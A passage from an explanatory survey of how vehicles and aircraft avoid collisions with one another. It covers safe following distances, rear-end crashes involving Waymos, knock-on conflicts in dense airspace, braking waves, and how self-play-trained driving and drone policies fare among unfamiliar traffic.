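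Koopman and colleagues then calculated the safe following distance at 25 m/s for various brakes and road surfaces. It ranged from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor ones, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one that could stop almost instantly. Because no car can keep 727 m back on a dry summer road, they propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own safe distance, and having the car switch between them. The proof then holds within each set, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one.

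The required gap also depends on what the rear car can do. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, but the distance a car needs to swerve into a free lane grows roughly in proportion to speed. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) therefore derives a shorter following distance at high speed for cars that can swerve, and keeps the braking distance at low speed. When the rear car swerves, the next car back may suddenly be behind a different car that is braking, so the proof allows the next car back two reaction times instead of one.

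### Human drivers behind automated cars

People run into the back of automated cars, as one would expect if automated cars react faster than people. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that this was the most common type of crash for early test cars from September 2014 to March 2017, and twice as frequent as for conventional cars. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) classified 322 crashes. The largest category was rear-end crashes with the front car stopped (32.6%), and another 10.9% were rear-end crashes with the front car slowing down.

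Most of the recent cases have little to do with sudden braking. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Of those 48 Waymos, 24 were waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, 13 were moving and six were giving way to someone. A driver who hits a car waiting at a red light would probably have hit any car there. In a couple of cases the Waymo may have braked unnecessarily, once after detecting an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

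A high share of rear-end crashes also doesn't imply a high rate of them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas, excluding freeways. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the car ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often, but that figure is based on 13 crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. Rear-end crashes make up a large share of Waymo's crashes mainly because its cars cause so few.

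*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same imbalance across all American operators. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were struck, compared with 1.00 for human drivers. Abrupt braking could exaggerate that difference by making driverless cars easier to hit. Jang saw no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary at impact less often than human-driven cars (52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65%). That comparison would reveal cars stopping unexpectedly, but it is much weaker at detecting sharp braking, because a car that is still rolling when hit counts as moving.

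The mileage comparison is the better evidence, and it gives no sign that people hit Waymos more often than they hit one another. Neither analysis can show whether gentler braking would prevent some of the remaining crashes, because neither measured how hard the automated cars braked or how closely the other drivers were following.

### Two aircraft and a slow climber

Aircraft usually avoid each other by climbing or descending, and the direction each one takes matters as much as its performance. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), collision avoidance systems issue instructions about 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, and a standard instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If two aircraft at the same altitude have 20 seconds to manoeuvre and reach their climb or descent rates instantly, one moving at 1,500 feet per minute changes altitude by 500 feet,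 while a drone that can manage only 500 feet per minute changes altitude by 167 feet.

| Pair | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 1,500 ft/min | 1,000 ft apart | 0 ft apart |
| One at 1,500, one at 500 ft/min | 667 ft apart | 333 ft apart |
| Both at 500 ft/min | 333 ft apart | 0 ft apart |

When the two aircraft coordinate, the slow drone reduces their separation by a third, but when both climb by mistake, only their difference in performance separates them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS II assumes a pilot takes five seconds to respond. That delay leaves 15 seconds to manoeuvre, which reduces the separation from 1,000 feet to 750 without the slow drone, and from 667 feet to 500 with it.

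*Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) studied DAIDALUS, software that shows a drone's pilot which manoeuvres would keep it clear of other traffic. Unlike TCAS II units, which agree on directions by radio, DAIDALUS has no explicit coordination, so two pilots who both follow it can both choose to climb. Aircraft with identical policies cannot escape a vertical conflict by doing the same thing, but two that meet head-on will pass each other safely if both turn right.

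Some drones cannot follow collision avoidance instructions designed for airliners. The Global Hawk, a large military drone, cannot climb at 1,500 feet per minute above about 30,000 feet. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016) has small drones turn because their climb performance is limited and they may also have a legal ceiling. The drone versions of ACAS X use lower climb and descent rates and add turns to compensate.

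Giving a slow-climbing aircraft the option to climb can bring it closer to other aircraft. In 108,000 simulated encounters between a drone and a light aircraft, withholding climb and descent guidance once the two were too close increased their minimum vertical separation by roughly 50 feet, or their horizontal separation by 500 to 800 feet. Both the drone's climb performance and its sensor errors affected the result.

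### Policies that may change only speed or only heading

Researchers often make training easier by giving a learned policy far fewer actions than the aircraft can perform. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), each aircraft could only slow down, hold its speed or speed up, once every 12 seconds. In *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each drone could only turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, every two seconds. A policy can score well in such a simulator even if none of its allowed actions would resolve some encounters.

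Avoiding collisions by changing speed alone is attractive because planners want air taxis to stay inside narrow corridors. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) built a speed-only version of ACAS X and compared it with versions that only turn or only climb and descend. They compared the systems by risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In encounters based on American radar data, the speed-only system's risk ratio was 6 to 69 times higher than those of the other two. In a second set of encounters, it issued three to four times as many alerts.

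The geometry explains most of this. If two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same altitude, slowing down postpones the collision without preventing it. Overtaking is also a problem when the faster aircraft cannot slow down in time. Even in a crossing encounter, speed changes take a long time to work. The system changed speed at 0.0625 g, a rate chosen partly for passenger comfort. After 20 seconds at that rate, an aircraft is only about 400 feet along its path from where it would otherwise have been, which is less than the 500-foot horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision.

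Under a policy that only allows turns, an aircraft has to leave its corridor to avoid traffic, cannot wait, and needs forward speed before a turn changes its path. Katz and colleagues also tested hovering aircraft and required them to reach 30 knots before a turn took effect, which takes about 25 seconds at an acceleration of 0.0625 g. The risk ratio in these encounters was 0.172 for turning and 0.209 for speed changes, but only 0.028 for climbing and descending. An aircraft that turns slowly also has to start turning earlier, so it needs to detect traffic from further away. Jack, Hardy and Hoffler examined this trade-off in *Analysis of Influence of UAS Speed Range and Turn Performance*, in support of a NASA project.

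Giving an aircraft more ways to avoid a collision does not always make it safer. When simulated aircraft carried out every instruction, combining speed changes with turns or climbs lowered the risk slightly but produced many more alerts. However, a human pilot may follow one instruction and ignore the others. In one model, pilots ignored all instructions 10% of the time and otherwise often followed only some of them, sometimes changing only their speed. In that model, adding speed changes to a system that already had turns and climbs raised the probability of a near mid-air collision by 44%.

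A policy may also choose an action that its aircraft cannot perform. The learned policy in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) can change speed and altitude, but an action that would take the aircraft outside its performance limits has no effect. If a neighbouring aircraft plans its path around a climb that the first aircraft cannot perform, it will not get the separation it planned for.

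### Everywhere a neighbour could be

The following distance is based on one thing a neighbour might do, but a more general method accounts for everything it might do. A vehicle's reachable set R(t) contains every position it could occupy t seconds from now, using any sequence of actions in its action set. A plan is safe whatever the neighbours do if it keeps the controlled vehicle outside all of their reachable sets at every moment.

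These sets grow quickly. If a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², its possible positions along the lane span 5.5 m after one second. After three seconds they span 44 m, from where it would stop under full braking to where it would be under full acceleration. If it can also accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it can move across a 3.5-metre lane in 1.3 seconds. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has neighbours on both sides, and either could be in its lane after 1.3 seconds. Braking does not help, because there is also a car behind. No action is safe against everything the neighbours could physically do, even though nobody has done anything wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car could avoid such situations only by staying parked.

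Milder versions of the problem occur with one neighbour. If the rear car in the following example assumes no limit on the front car's braking, it has to treat that car as standing still, and the gap it needs rises from 39.1 to 95.3 m. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes two automated cars stuck at a zebra crossing because the set computed for a single pedestrian is too large. According to *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017), Volvo's City Safety system, an early production example, avoided this by looking only half a second ahead and working only below 35 mph. At higher speeds, the car's own reachable set became so large that the system would have intervened far too often.

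Engineers usually shrink the sets by assuming that neighbouring vehicles obey traffic law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes software that first computes everywhere another car could go, then removes whatever the rules forbid, such as overtaking past a no-passing sign. Some of the remaining positions can be reached only by breaking the rule earlier. Taking the car's motion into account removes those too, which makes it more likely that a safe path exists.

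The smaller sets give a weaker guarantee. According to *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022), a planner that avoids them may still collide, but it will not be at fault. *SanDRA* (2025) has a similar limit. It uses a language model to propose driving actions and a reachability check to test them in turn until one passes, but its guarantee covers only neighbours that behave as its traffic rules and models assume.

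*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* suggests another way to be less cautious. A car will see what its neighbours actually do and can respond then, so it needs only a safe response to each possibility, rather than a single path, chosen now, that avoids everything they might do over the next several seconds. This works as long as the sensors keep working and the car still has enough braking or steering to respond. No planning method, including this one, can guarantee that an aircraft will escape an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable, since the intruder can match every move it makes (*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, 2021).

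## How does one avoidance manoeuvre cause the next conflict?

An aircraft or car that moves to avoid one vehicle may enter space that another is about to use. That space is usually empty in light traffic, but as traffic gets denser, one manoeuvre can set off a chain of others.

### Three aircraft and one turn

Suppose aircraft A and B are 80 nautical miles apart at the same altitude, flying straight at each other at 480 knots each. They will meet in five minutes, and aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. Aircraft C is flying alongside A, seven miles to its right. C is not in conflict with either aircraft, because it will stay seven miles from A and pass seven miles from B.

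A and B each turn right by about 3.6 degrees, which moves each of them 2.5 miles sideways by the time they pass and gives them the five miles they need. But A is now drifting towards C at half a mile a minute. In four minutes the two will be closer than five miles, and a minute later 4.5 miles apart. This is a secondary conflict, because C was safe until A turned. C now has to move right, and if a fourth aircraft is flying five miles beyond it, that move causes another conflict.

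Turning left would be no better, because B would then pass 4.5 miles from C. One solution is for B alone to turn right by about seven degrees while A flies straight on. If A and B each consider only the other, neither has any reason to prefer this solution.

### Counting the knock-on conflicts

Researchers measure this effect with the domino effect parameter. They run the same simulated traffic twice, once with avoidance switched on and once with every aircraft flying its planned route regardless:

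domino effect parameter = (conflicts with avoidance on ÷ conflicts with avoidance off) − 1

With A, B and C, avoidance turns one conflict into two, so the value is 1. The value can also be negative, because an aircraft that turns off its track sometimes avoids a later conflict with another aircraft.

A simple model shows how avoidance can start to create more conflicts than it prevents as traffic grows. Suppose that resolving a conflict prevents 0.2 later conflicts on average and creates 0.1 new ones for every 20 aircraft in the area. Let r be the number created minus the number prevented. The extra conflicts have knock-on effects of their own, so the N conflicts that would occur without avoidance become N(1 + r + r² + …) = N/(1 − r). N itself grows with the square of the number of aircraft, because the number of pairs does.

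| Aircraft | Conflicts, avoidance off | r | Conflicts, avoidance on | Domino effect parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | −0.1 | 91 | −0.09 |
| 40 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 80 | 1,600 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 6,400 | 0.6 | 16,000 | 1.5 |

At 240 aircraft, r reaches 1, so each conflict causes one more on average and the sum has no limit. The chain ends only when aircraft leave the area. The numbers are invented, but in any airspace where r rises with traffic, r reaches 1 at some level of traffic.

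A conflict is only a predicted loss of separation, so a high value means that aircraft are constantly manoeuvring to avoid one another, not necessarily that they are in danger. The number of actual losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, measures danger more directly.

### Four avoidance methods in dense traffic

*Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Delft University of Technology, 2023) compared four avoidance methods in simulated airliner and drone traffic. The airliners had to stay five nautical miles apart and the drones 50 metres. Every method looked five minutes ahead and could change heading and speed.

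| Method | How it chooses a manoeuvre | Conflicts | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) | Finds the smallest sidestep from each conflicting neighbour and adds them up | Second fewest | Fewest |
| Solution Space Diagram (SSD) | Finds the smallest change that avoids all neighbours at once | Fewest | Most |
| Negotiation | Aircraft broadcast their intended manoeuvres and revise them, for up to five rounds | Most | Few among airliners, more among drones |
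| Central cost | One computer redirects aircraft in turn, choosing the cheapest path for each | Slightly fewer than negotiation | About as few as MVP among drones, more among airliners |

All four methods prevented most losses of separation, and all produced more knock-on conflicts as traffic grew. Negotiation had the highest domino effect parameter. In heavy traffic, the aircraft could use up all five negotiation rounds before agreeing, which left some conflicts unresolved for longer.

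Surprisingly, SSD caused the fewest conflicts but let the most aircraft get too close (see the first two rows). It rules out every combination of speed and heading that would lead to a conflict. In crowded airspace, that can be every combination the aircraft is able to fly, and SSD then does nothing. A safety filter with contradictory constraints can get stuck in the same way. MVP always produces a manoeuvre, even if it sends the aircraft towards another one.

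Ribeiro also thinks some secondary conflicts are useful. Each one pushes another aircraft outwards, so a local crowd spreads in a wave into emptier airspace, which makes room for later manoeuvres. This is plausible, but the comparison with SSD is weak evidence for it, because SSD's tendency to give up could explain the difference on its own.

Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2020), in *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning*, trained three networks to adjust MVP's settings. One lost points only for losses of separation, and the other two also lost points for conflicts or for time spent in conflict. These two had fewer conflicts but more losses of separation. They also changed altitude in about 80% of their manoeuvres, which scattered the traffic into several layers and made later conflicts harder to resolve. The experiment shows that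 reducing conflicts can be the wrong target, but it doesn't show that the conflicts themselves were beneficial.

These drones flew at densities of 1.2 to 1.8 per square nautical mile and had to stay 400 metres apart. Even at the lowest density, avoidance produced more conflicts than flying straight. For comparison, an earlier test of MVP and SSD with airliners used at most 27 aircraft in 10,000 square nautical miles.

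### What learning changed

The Delft group used reinforcement learning in two ways. In some experiments, a trained network chose settings for MVP, such as how far ahead to look and whether to change heading, speed or altitude, and MVP then calculated the manoeuvre. In *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022), the network flew the drones without MVP. The table compares losses of separation under both approaches with those under MVP at fixed settings. Densities are in drones per square nautical mile, and the results for the network flying without MVP are from the version with no altitude changes.

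| What the network decided | Training density | Below it | At it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP's settings (2020) | 1.5 | Fewer (at 1.2) | Fewer | More (at 1.8) |
| Every change of heading and speed (2022) | 4 | Fewer (at 2) | About the same | Worse (at 6) |
| MVP's settings (2023) | 4 | Fewer (at 2) | Fewer | Fewer (at 6) |

Only the 2023 version kept its advantage in traffic heavier than it had trained in. It had better information, namely the distance, heading and predicted closest approach of the four nearest aircraft, whereas the 2020 version received only the number of conflicting neighbours in front, behind and to each side. The network that flew without MVP had similar information to the 2023 version and still did badly in heavy traffic, so MVP's calculation probably mattered too.

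At its fixed settings, MVP always used a look-ahead time of 300 seconds, while the 2023 network varied it. When the network could also use altitude, it used turns and speed changes without a climb or descent in about 47% of cases, with a look-ahead time of 512 seconds on average. In about 51% of cases it added an altitude change and used a look-ahead time of only 137 seconds. In effect, it dealt with distant conflicts by turning early and with imminent ones by leaving the layer. This approach led to more conflicts, a higher domino effect parameter and longer flights than MVP alone, but fewer losses of separation.

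When the network flew by itself, the version that controlled heading and speed usually turned right, whatever the geometry, and the version that also controlled altitude usually turned left. Either convention works when two drones running the same version meet head-on. But if a right-turning drone met a left-turning one head-on, both would swerve to the same side. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test that pairing.

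Cuppen, in *Conflict Prioritization with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to stop SSD from failing to find a manoeuvre by using a network to choose which neighbours it should temporarily ignore. Ignoring a neighbour can make sense because it will probably move too, and a small turn that avoids two aircraft may be better than a U-turn that avoids three. In 20 training scenarios with 11 airliners each, losses of separation fell from 46 to 12, but conflicts rose from 744 to 789.

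The network did poorly in unfamiliar traffic, so Cuppen studied its choices and wrote fixed rules based on them. The rules improved SSD in tests with 30 to 70 airliners, but MVP still had fewer losses of separation.

All these results come from simulations with no wind and exact knowledge of every aircraft's position. In the drone experiments, all the traffic started at one altitude, so climbing took a drone away from nearly all the others. It would not do so in airspace with several busy layers. Ribeiro concluded that learning alone could not yet outperform the geometric methods, but that learning could improve the settings engineers had chosen by hand.

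### Aircraft that separate themselves

Free flight, proposed in 1995, would let airline crews use onboard software to keep their distance from other aircraft without instructions from controllers. Researchers disagreed for years about whether knock-on conflicts would make it unsafe in heavy traffic. Trials with pilots in flight simulators went well, but mid-air collisions happen perhaps once in a billion flight hours, far too rarely for such trials to reveal the risk.

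*In Search of Positive Emergent Behaviour of Air Traffic* (Blom, 2014) compares two free-flight designs. Blom and his colleagues estimated the risk of each with rare-event simulation, which splits the path to a collision into steps that are each more likely than the collision itself and multiplies their probabilities. In the earlier design, each aircraft dealt only with the nearest aircraft and broadcast its position and destination. In the later one, each aircraft took all the others into account and also broadcast its planned path, with times. Blom judged the earlier design unfavourably at very high traffic levels and the later one favourably, although pilots had coped well with both.

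The later design has four layers. The outer two, central control of traffic flows and last-resort collision avoidance, already exist, so the researchers simulated only the two in between. In the planning layer, each aircraft looks for conflicts ten minutes ahead. Aircraft nearer their destination have priority, and the one with the lowest priority must find a path free of conflicts for the next 15 minutes. If it cannot, it broadcasts the best path it has and declares itself "handicapped", which raises its priority. In the tactical layer, aircraft look three minutes ahead for conflicts that planning did not prevent. Any aircraft that detects one must change course at once, without waiting for the other aircraft.

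*Emergent Behaviour* (Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa, 2016) describes how this design performed with three times the traffic of a busy cruising sector in 2005. The planned paths could be as little as five nautical miles apart, with no extra margin. Even so, the probability of two aircraft coming within a given distance of each other dropped steeply as that distance fell from 5.3 to 4.3 miles. Below 4.3 miles the probability levelled off, at a value that depended on how reliable the onboard equipment was. Serious breaches of the minimum distance were much rarer than in British controlled airspace at the time.

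The tactical layer produced nearly all of that steep drop, but it depended on the planning layer. When the researchers ran the simulation without a properly working planning layer, the drop disappeared. The tactical layer could resolve a few leftover conflicts, but it could not manage all of the traffic.

The two layers together also did better than the designers had expected. A NASA study had found that planning alone could cope with large wind-forecast errors only if paths were eight miles apart. With both layers, five miles was enough, and forecast errors of up to 30 metres per second made only a modest difference. Blom and colleagues call this positive emergent behaviour.

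They then raised the traffic from three to six times the 2005 level, looking for a sudden breakdown like the one at 240 aircraft in the model above. Flights became gradually less efficient above three times the 2005 level, which is the traffic Blom says the design can carry safely, but they found no sudden breakdown.

The random-traffic simulations show that dense traffic without controllers need not break down if the aircraft share their plans. But they contained only aircraft in level flight, all following the same design, so they provide little evidence about climbing and descending traffic, or about aircraft from manufacturers with different rules. Blom's view that the dispute is settled in favour of free flight is therefore too strong.

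### Braking waves

On a road, the chain usually runs backwards along a single lane, so the driver who starts it doesn't see its effects. Suppose cars are travelling at 50 km/h and one of them slows by 5 km/h. The driver behind reacts a moment late, after the gap has shrunk, and has to drop below 45 km/h to restore it. If each follower amplifies the slowdown by 10%, the tenth slows by 13 km/h, the twentieth slows by 34 km/h, and the twenty-fifth stops.

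Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a slowdown shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2020), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, on seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles of driving. All seven were string unstable, although adaptive cruise control could in principle do better than a human driver because it reacts consistently. In a line of identical cars, a 6 mph slowdown at the front grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's system switched itself off. Each system can follow a single car well, so a test with two cars could easily miss the problem.

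An automated car can also absorb a stop-and-go wave by leaving a larger gap ahead and letting that gap shrink instead of braking. Stern, Cui and colleagues demonstrated this in *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They had more than 20 cars drive around a circular track, where waves formed without any obstacle, and damped the waves by controlling the speed of one car.

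Slowdowns are harder to contain on a motorway. If one car in 20 is automated and the other 19 each amplify a slowdown by 10%, the automated car has to cut it to about 16% of its size to stop it growing from one group of 20 to the next. Other drivers may also move into the gap that the automated car leaves in front.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest field test so far, in which researchers put 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. They had trained the control policy in simulation, using recordings of traffic on the same motorway. The policy needed only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, so the cars did not have to communicate. The researchers estimated that traffic around the controlled cars used 15 to 20% less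 energy.

That estimate relies on a fuel-use model and on comparing vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further away. This is weaker evidence than comparing the same traffic with and without the controlled cars, which nobody can do on a public motorway. The track experiment provides that comparison, but without lane changes or junctions.

### Learned route choice

Cars that never meet can also delay one another by choosing the same road. Suppose 1,000 cars can take either of two roads, and each road takes ten minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. An even split gives everyone a 15-minute journey. If 600 cars take the first road, it takes 16 minutes and the second takes 14. If every car responds by taking the second road the next day, the journey takes 20 minutes, and the day after that they all switch back. Real learning is more gradual, but this is the same instability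 as at the one-lane gap. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (2025), Psarou, Akman and colleagues simulated automated cars learning routes among human drivers. Standard learning algorithms often failed to settle on the best solution or took a very long time to do so, and the human drivers could end up with longer journeys. The researchers argue that training in simulation alone would not solve this, because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes, and that training on real streets would put a whole city through the unstable period.

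## Does training vehicles together make them safe with strangers?

Vehicles that learn together in a simulator usually become good at avoiding one another. On real streets they would also meet people and other companies' vehicles, which took no part in their training. Researchers have measured how well vehicles avoid their training partners far more often than how well they avoid strangers.

### How vehicles train together

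In self-play, the same policy controls every vehicle in a simulator. As the vehicles drive, the training program records each one's observations, actions and rewards. The program then improves the policy by reinforcement learning and loads the new version into every vehicle for the next round. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that nobody has to design increasingly hard scenes, because the traffic improves along with the policy.

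Self-play had its first great successes in games such as Go. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play can produce strong play against any opponent when one player's gain is always the other's loss. But drivers also have to coordinate, and copies of one policy can settle on a convention that is "alien" to people. A car rewarded only for arriving safely might even learn to drive in reverse.

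In league training, one policy learns with a varied set of partners, drawn from older versions of itself and separately trained policies. It cannot rely on one partner's habits, and training with the older versions keeps it from forgetting how to deal with weaker partners.

Centralised training with separate execution gives the training program more information than the vehicles have. The program trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the reward still to come. An action counts as good if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated. Vehicles do not need the critic after training, so it can use information that no vehicle will have on the road, such as what every neighbour intends to do. This can make learning more stable, but the critic is trained only with the partners in the simulator, so it offers no protection against unfamiliar ones.

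### Drones in a racing league

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones in a league, then raced them against each other and a human champion. The drones weigh 220 grams and reach 22 m/s on a 75-metre indoor course with seven gates. Each policy received the relative position and velocity of every other drone. It earned reward for progress and for being ahead, and lost reward for crashing or flying very close to an opponent.

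During training, 75% of the opponents were earlier versions of the learner. The program saved about 55 of these and chose recent ones more often, so by the end the newest was about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest. The remaining opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four had trained alone, purely for speed, and could not observe other drones. The other 16 came from a group of four drones that had trained together, each with its own network.

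The drones trained together almost never hit each other, because each had learned a different racing line. When the researchers raced each drone against copies of itself, the copies all took the same line and completed only about 60% of the race on average. Testing only the original four together would have made them look safe.

League-trained drones completed about 90% of the race against three copies of themselves, but only 56% against seven. Their crash rate averaged 23.30% across races of all sizes, compared with 77.99% for drones trained alone. The paper's summary reports a 50% reduction, but the two figures give a 70% reduction. The comparison favors the league-trained drones because the drones trained alone could not see each other. In races of four, the drones trained alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

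A better test of how drones perform with strangers mixed policies from five versions of the training in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. League-trained drones completed the largest share of the race, while drones trained only against their own earlier versions completed about 80%. The league-trained drones were only slightly slower than drones trained alone, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap compared with 4.93. But most of the opponents had been trained in the same ways as those in the league's own pool, so the result supports training with varied partners but doesn't show what happens when a new partner is unlike any of them.

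The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss national champion.

| Race | Drones' average completion | Schaepper's average completion |
|---|---|---|
| One drone against Schaepper (5 races) | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper (4 races) | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper and a drone touched once in the nine races, which is encouraging, but the races tested avoidance only lightly. Schaepper usually fell behind and then crashed while trying to catch up, often into a gate, and a leading drone is in little danger from an opponent behind it, as Geles and colleagues say of earlier duels. The races also included no drones trained by other methods, so we cannot conclude from them that league training made encounters with a human safer. Every drone received the others' positions from a 42-camera tracking system, which a drone outdoors would not have.

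The simulator also modelled downwash, the air that a drone's propellers push down onto anything below. In a separate test, two drones flew in circles, one of them half a metre above the other, with 15 flights in each configuration. Lower drones trained with downwash kept a steady height and sped up to leave the disturbed air, while those trained without it varied in height and tended to fall behind. Simulating downwash changed what the drones learned, but the test did not measure how many racing crashes this prevented.

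### A billion kilometres among copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest self-play experiment in driving. The researchers used GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple, to train one policy on 1.6 billion km of driving, about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days. Each simulated world had up to 150 road users and used a variation of one of eight artificial maps. The same policy controlled every road user, but varying the penalties for collisions, running red lights and hard braking gave them different driving styles.

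No road user could observe another's style. Each had to cope with neighbours that might run a light or, occasionally, drive against the traffic. This is a limited form of partner diversity. *SHRED* (2026) points out that the pedestrians and cyclists moved according to the same equations as the cars. Its method gives each type of road user different dynamics, rewards and goals.

The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that this figure comes from an evaluation in self-play, so it applies only to traffic made up of the policy's own copies. The policy also beat the previous best result on three public benchmarks, which provide better evidence about strangers because their cars ran software it had never encountered.

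In one benchmark, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed the rest to other cars making a collision unavoidable or to scenes that began with a collision. They were assessing their own policy, but released videos of the incidents for others to check.

The paper misleadingly describes this testing as "amidst human drivers". In the two benchmarks built from real recordings, the other cars' speeds were controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that speeds a car up towards a target speed and slows it down when it gets too close to the car ahead. In one benchmark the cars followed paths that human drivers had taken, but no human was there to react to the policy. The tests show that self-play on this scale can prepare a policy for several kinds of unfamiliar software.

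Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated drivers on thousands of scenes from Waymo recordings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that these drivers completed more than 99% of their journeys with very few collisions. This is weak evidence that they would be safe with strangers, because a driver can reliably reach its goal among copies of itself and still do badly in other traffic.

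### When the traffic changes

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a self-play policy and tested it among different kinds of traffic in 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo recordings. The policy caused almost no collisions among cars that drove as it did, but about ten times as many among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. The gap did not close over 100 billion steps of training.

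They also tried a remedy in which a hand-written planner proposes 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds and checks each one. If none is acceptable, the learned policy takes over, and the program simulates the policy's preferred actions one second ahead before choosing one. The table shows scores out of 100. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal.

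| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | With the hand-written planner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy of the same kind | 59 | 74 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 45 | 57 |
| Policy that imitates human driving | 47 | 63 |
| Recorded drivers, who do not react | 37 | 52 |
| Cautious drivers from a different self-play run | 40 | 39 |

The planner raised the score in every kind of traffic except the cautious drivers, but the drop from familiar traffic to recorded drivers stayed at about 22 points. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with training partners, because the hand-written planner on its own, which had never trained with anyone, scored 29 among self-play cars, 24 among Intelligent Driver Model cars and 21 among recorded drivers. A planner that imitates human driving scored higher among recorded drivers (38) than among self-play cars (34), so self-play traffic was not easier for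 every planner. Still, the kind of traffic affected the score of a planner with no training partners, so the tenfold rise in collisions is stronger evidence of overfitting than the scores are.

Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that GIGAFLOW avoided this problem through its hidden driving styles. That is plausible, but GIGAFLOW also trained for about ten times as many steps, with noisy observations and altered maps, and nobody has tested which of these prevented the problem. Sisask and colleagues also varied driving styles, in a much smaller experiment inspired by GIGAFLOW, and still concluded that their cars relied too heavily on others to cooperate. In some tests, a car that pulled out to overtake met an oncoming car, and both braked and never moved again.

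Their experiment also shows that a careful car can do little about a careless one. In 49% of collisions during training, at least one car had a very low penalty for colliding (less than a tenth of the maximum), though only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's penalty made little difference.

### Which road rules emerge

Researchers have long hoped that learned drivers would discover the rules of the road for themselves. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated drivers to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. The drivers developed seven social behaviours, including obeying traffic signals and keeping to lanes. Dense traffic and noisy perception were the two most important conditions for these behaviours to emerge.

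Sisask and colleagues trained their policy on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, and checked which rules it followed. The policy turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes, but other rules emerged only partly or not at all.

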